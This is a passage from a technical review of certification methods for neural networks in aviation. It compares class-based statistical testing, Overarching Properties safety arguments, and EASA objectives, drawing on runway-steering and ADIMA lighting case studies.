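Peleska and colleagues cautiously count every undiscovered class as dangerous. They test in batches, each large enough to contain at least one image from every known class, and calculate an upper confidence limit from the variation between batches.

The worked example of the method uses invented figures because no public collection of real railway obstacles existed. Ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, give 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of missed obstacles and three of false alarms, making 330 error classes in total. If misses and false alarms each occur on 2 per cent of images, a random sample would need about 53,000 images on average to include every error class at least once. The method requires several such batches.

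The method was designed for camera images, but this example does not show that it works on real ones. Adapting it to the landing system would also require defining what counts as an unchanged answer, since the runway extractor outputs continuous measurements instead of categories.

### Arguments based on Overarching Properties

A structured argument links a safety claim to the evidence for it. Under the Overarching Properties, which a working group developed with NASA and the FAA, an applicant has to argue that a product has three properties:

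- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what the users need.
- **Correctness:** the product behaves as specified under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the specification does not require has no unacceptable effect.

The applicant chooses the evidence, and the authority decides whether it is sufficient. Paul and colleagues tried this approach, at an assumed DAL A, in the FAA-sponsored study of a system that steers an aircraft along the runway after touchdown. The system has three cameras, each feeding a perception unit that has its own neural network, and the flight management system compares the three results.

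The tiny example network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline from grey images of 8 by 16 pixels. Its developers trained it on 179,327 simulated images of a single runway. On test images, its combined squared error was 2.7 to 3.7 in morning, afternoon and overcast conditions, but 15.7 at night.

Innocuity was the hardest property to argue for, because nobody can identify which parts of a network the specification does not require. Paul and colleagues instead require developers to identify every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable effect, and to mitigate each one in the network's requirements or in a later component. They concede that it is hard to prove the list complete.

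One of their sample requirements is that the flight management system must announce a failure when all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles. A mistake shared by all the networks would go unnoticed, as it would with the four models in Daedalean's runway extractor. Another requirement is that the network must compute the angle between the aircraft and the centreline, but it sets no maximum error, so even the poor results at night would not clearly violate it.

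Paul and colleagues leave open how to assign a network a failure probability, as is done for a sensor, and how to test efficiently whether data are representative. EASA and Daedalean tried to answer these questions with measured error rates and coverage analysis. A structured argument makes it obvious that such evidence is missing but does not supply it.

### Two frameworks applied to one system

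*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) applies both EASA's objectives and the Overarching Properties to ADIMA, a system that identifies lamps and other devices from their electrical characteristics. ADIMA could control cabin lighting at DAL D or emergency lighting at DAL A. One network identifies the colour of a light-emitting diode (LED), and an autoencoder rejects unfamiliar devices.

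The colour network classified all the training and validation data correctly. But it also assigned a colour to every motor and empty socket, usually with 100 per cent confidence. The autoencoder caught these errors, but it accepted an unfamiliar type of green LED that behaved electrically like a blue one. The perfect validation result was weak evidence because the team had split the measurements at random, so measurements of the same LED could appear in both sets.

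| | EASA's objectives | Overarching Properties |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A fixed list | An argument for one product |
| Main gaps found | No generalization bound (LM-04) or check of it after training (LM-14) | No proof that the operating conditions are complete, and no measure of sufficient testing |
| Difficulty with the framework | Many objectives assume a human user, and few change with the assurance level | The authority first has to approve the applicant's method |

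EASA's list showed specific work that was missing, and the Overarching Properties argument showed claims that the team did not know how to support. An applicant could use the list to plan the work and the argument to check whether that work would be enough. ADIMA's inputs are short series of electrical measurements, so its operating conditions should be much easier to describe than everything a landing camera might see.

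### How these methods fit with the reports' approach

| Evidence | What it can establish | Use with camera images |
|---|---|---|
| Test-set bound, as in the reports | A limit on the average error, with a stated confidence | Yes, if the images are independent and representative |
| Safety Net | Correct output at every grid point | No |
| Formal verification | A property for every image in a defined set | Yes, for views close to a known photograph |
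| Bremen class-based test | A limit on the error rate that allows for undiscovered classes | Designed for them, but illustrated only with invented figures |
| Overarching Properties | Whether the available evidence supports a safety claim | Yes, but other methods have to supply the evidence |

Daedalean's coverage ratio lets one image represent a whole cell of camera positions without justifying it. Formal verification could justify this, at least for images in the same light, by proving that the error stays within tolerance across the cell. The Bremen method could complement the analysis by estimating how often the network will encounter a kind of image that nobody has yet found.

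A Safety Net would be a better choice than a generalization bound for a function like Collins Aerospace's cruise altitude function, which has few inputs and a conventional algorithm that supplies the right answers. But it conflicts with the W-shaped process, because the German researchers used the same data for training, validation and testing. A network that has to generalize needs separate test data, but such data serve no purpose when the network only has to reproduce a finite table. EASA's draft guidance of June 2026 splits LM-04 into one objective before training and another after it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* argues that a complete check satisfies the second objective, but that theoretical bounds for large networks are still too loose to satisfy the first.

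The Bremen researchers also disagree with the reports about what makes test data varied. EASA and Daedalean describe variety in terms of conditions that people can name, such as distance and weather. Peleska and colleagues argue that human categories cannot establish whether a test has exercised the network thoroughly. Daedalean's network mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter, which supports their argument.

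The two methods also treat remaining errors differently. EASA and Daedalean accept a known frequency of errors if the rest of the system can tolerate it. Paul and colleagues require a mitigation for every identified way a wrong output could contribute to an unacceptable effect, however rare. Their rule is stricter for known failures, but it sets no limit on the frequency of unknown ones. A landing system would need both mitigations for known hazards, such as parallel runways, and a large random sample of landing approaches to bound how often anything else goes wrong.
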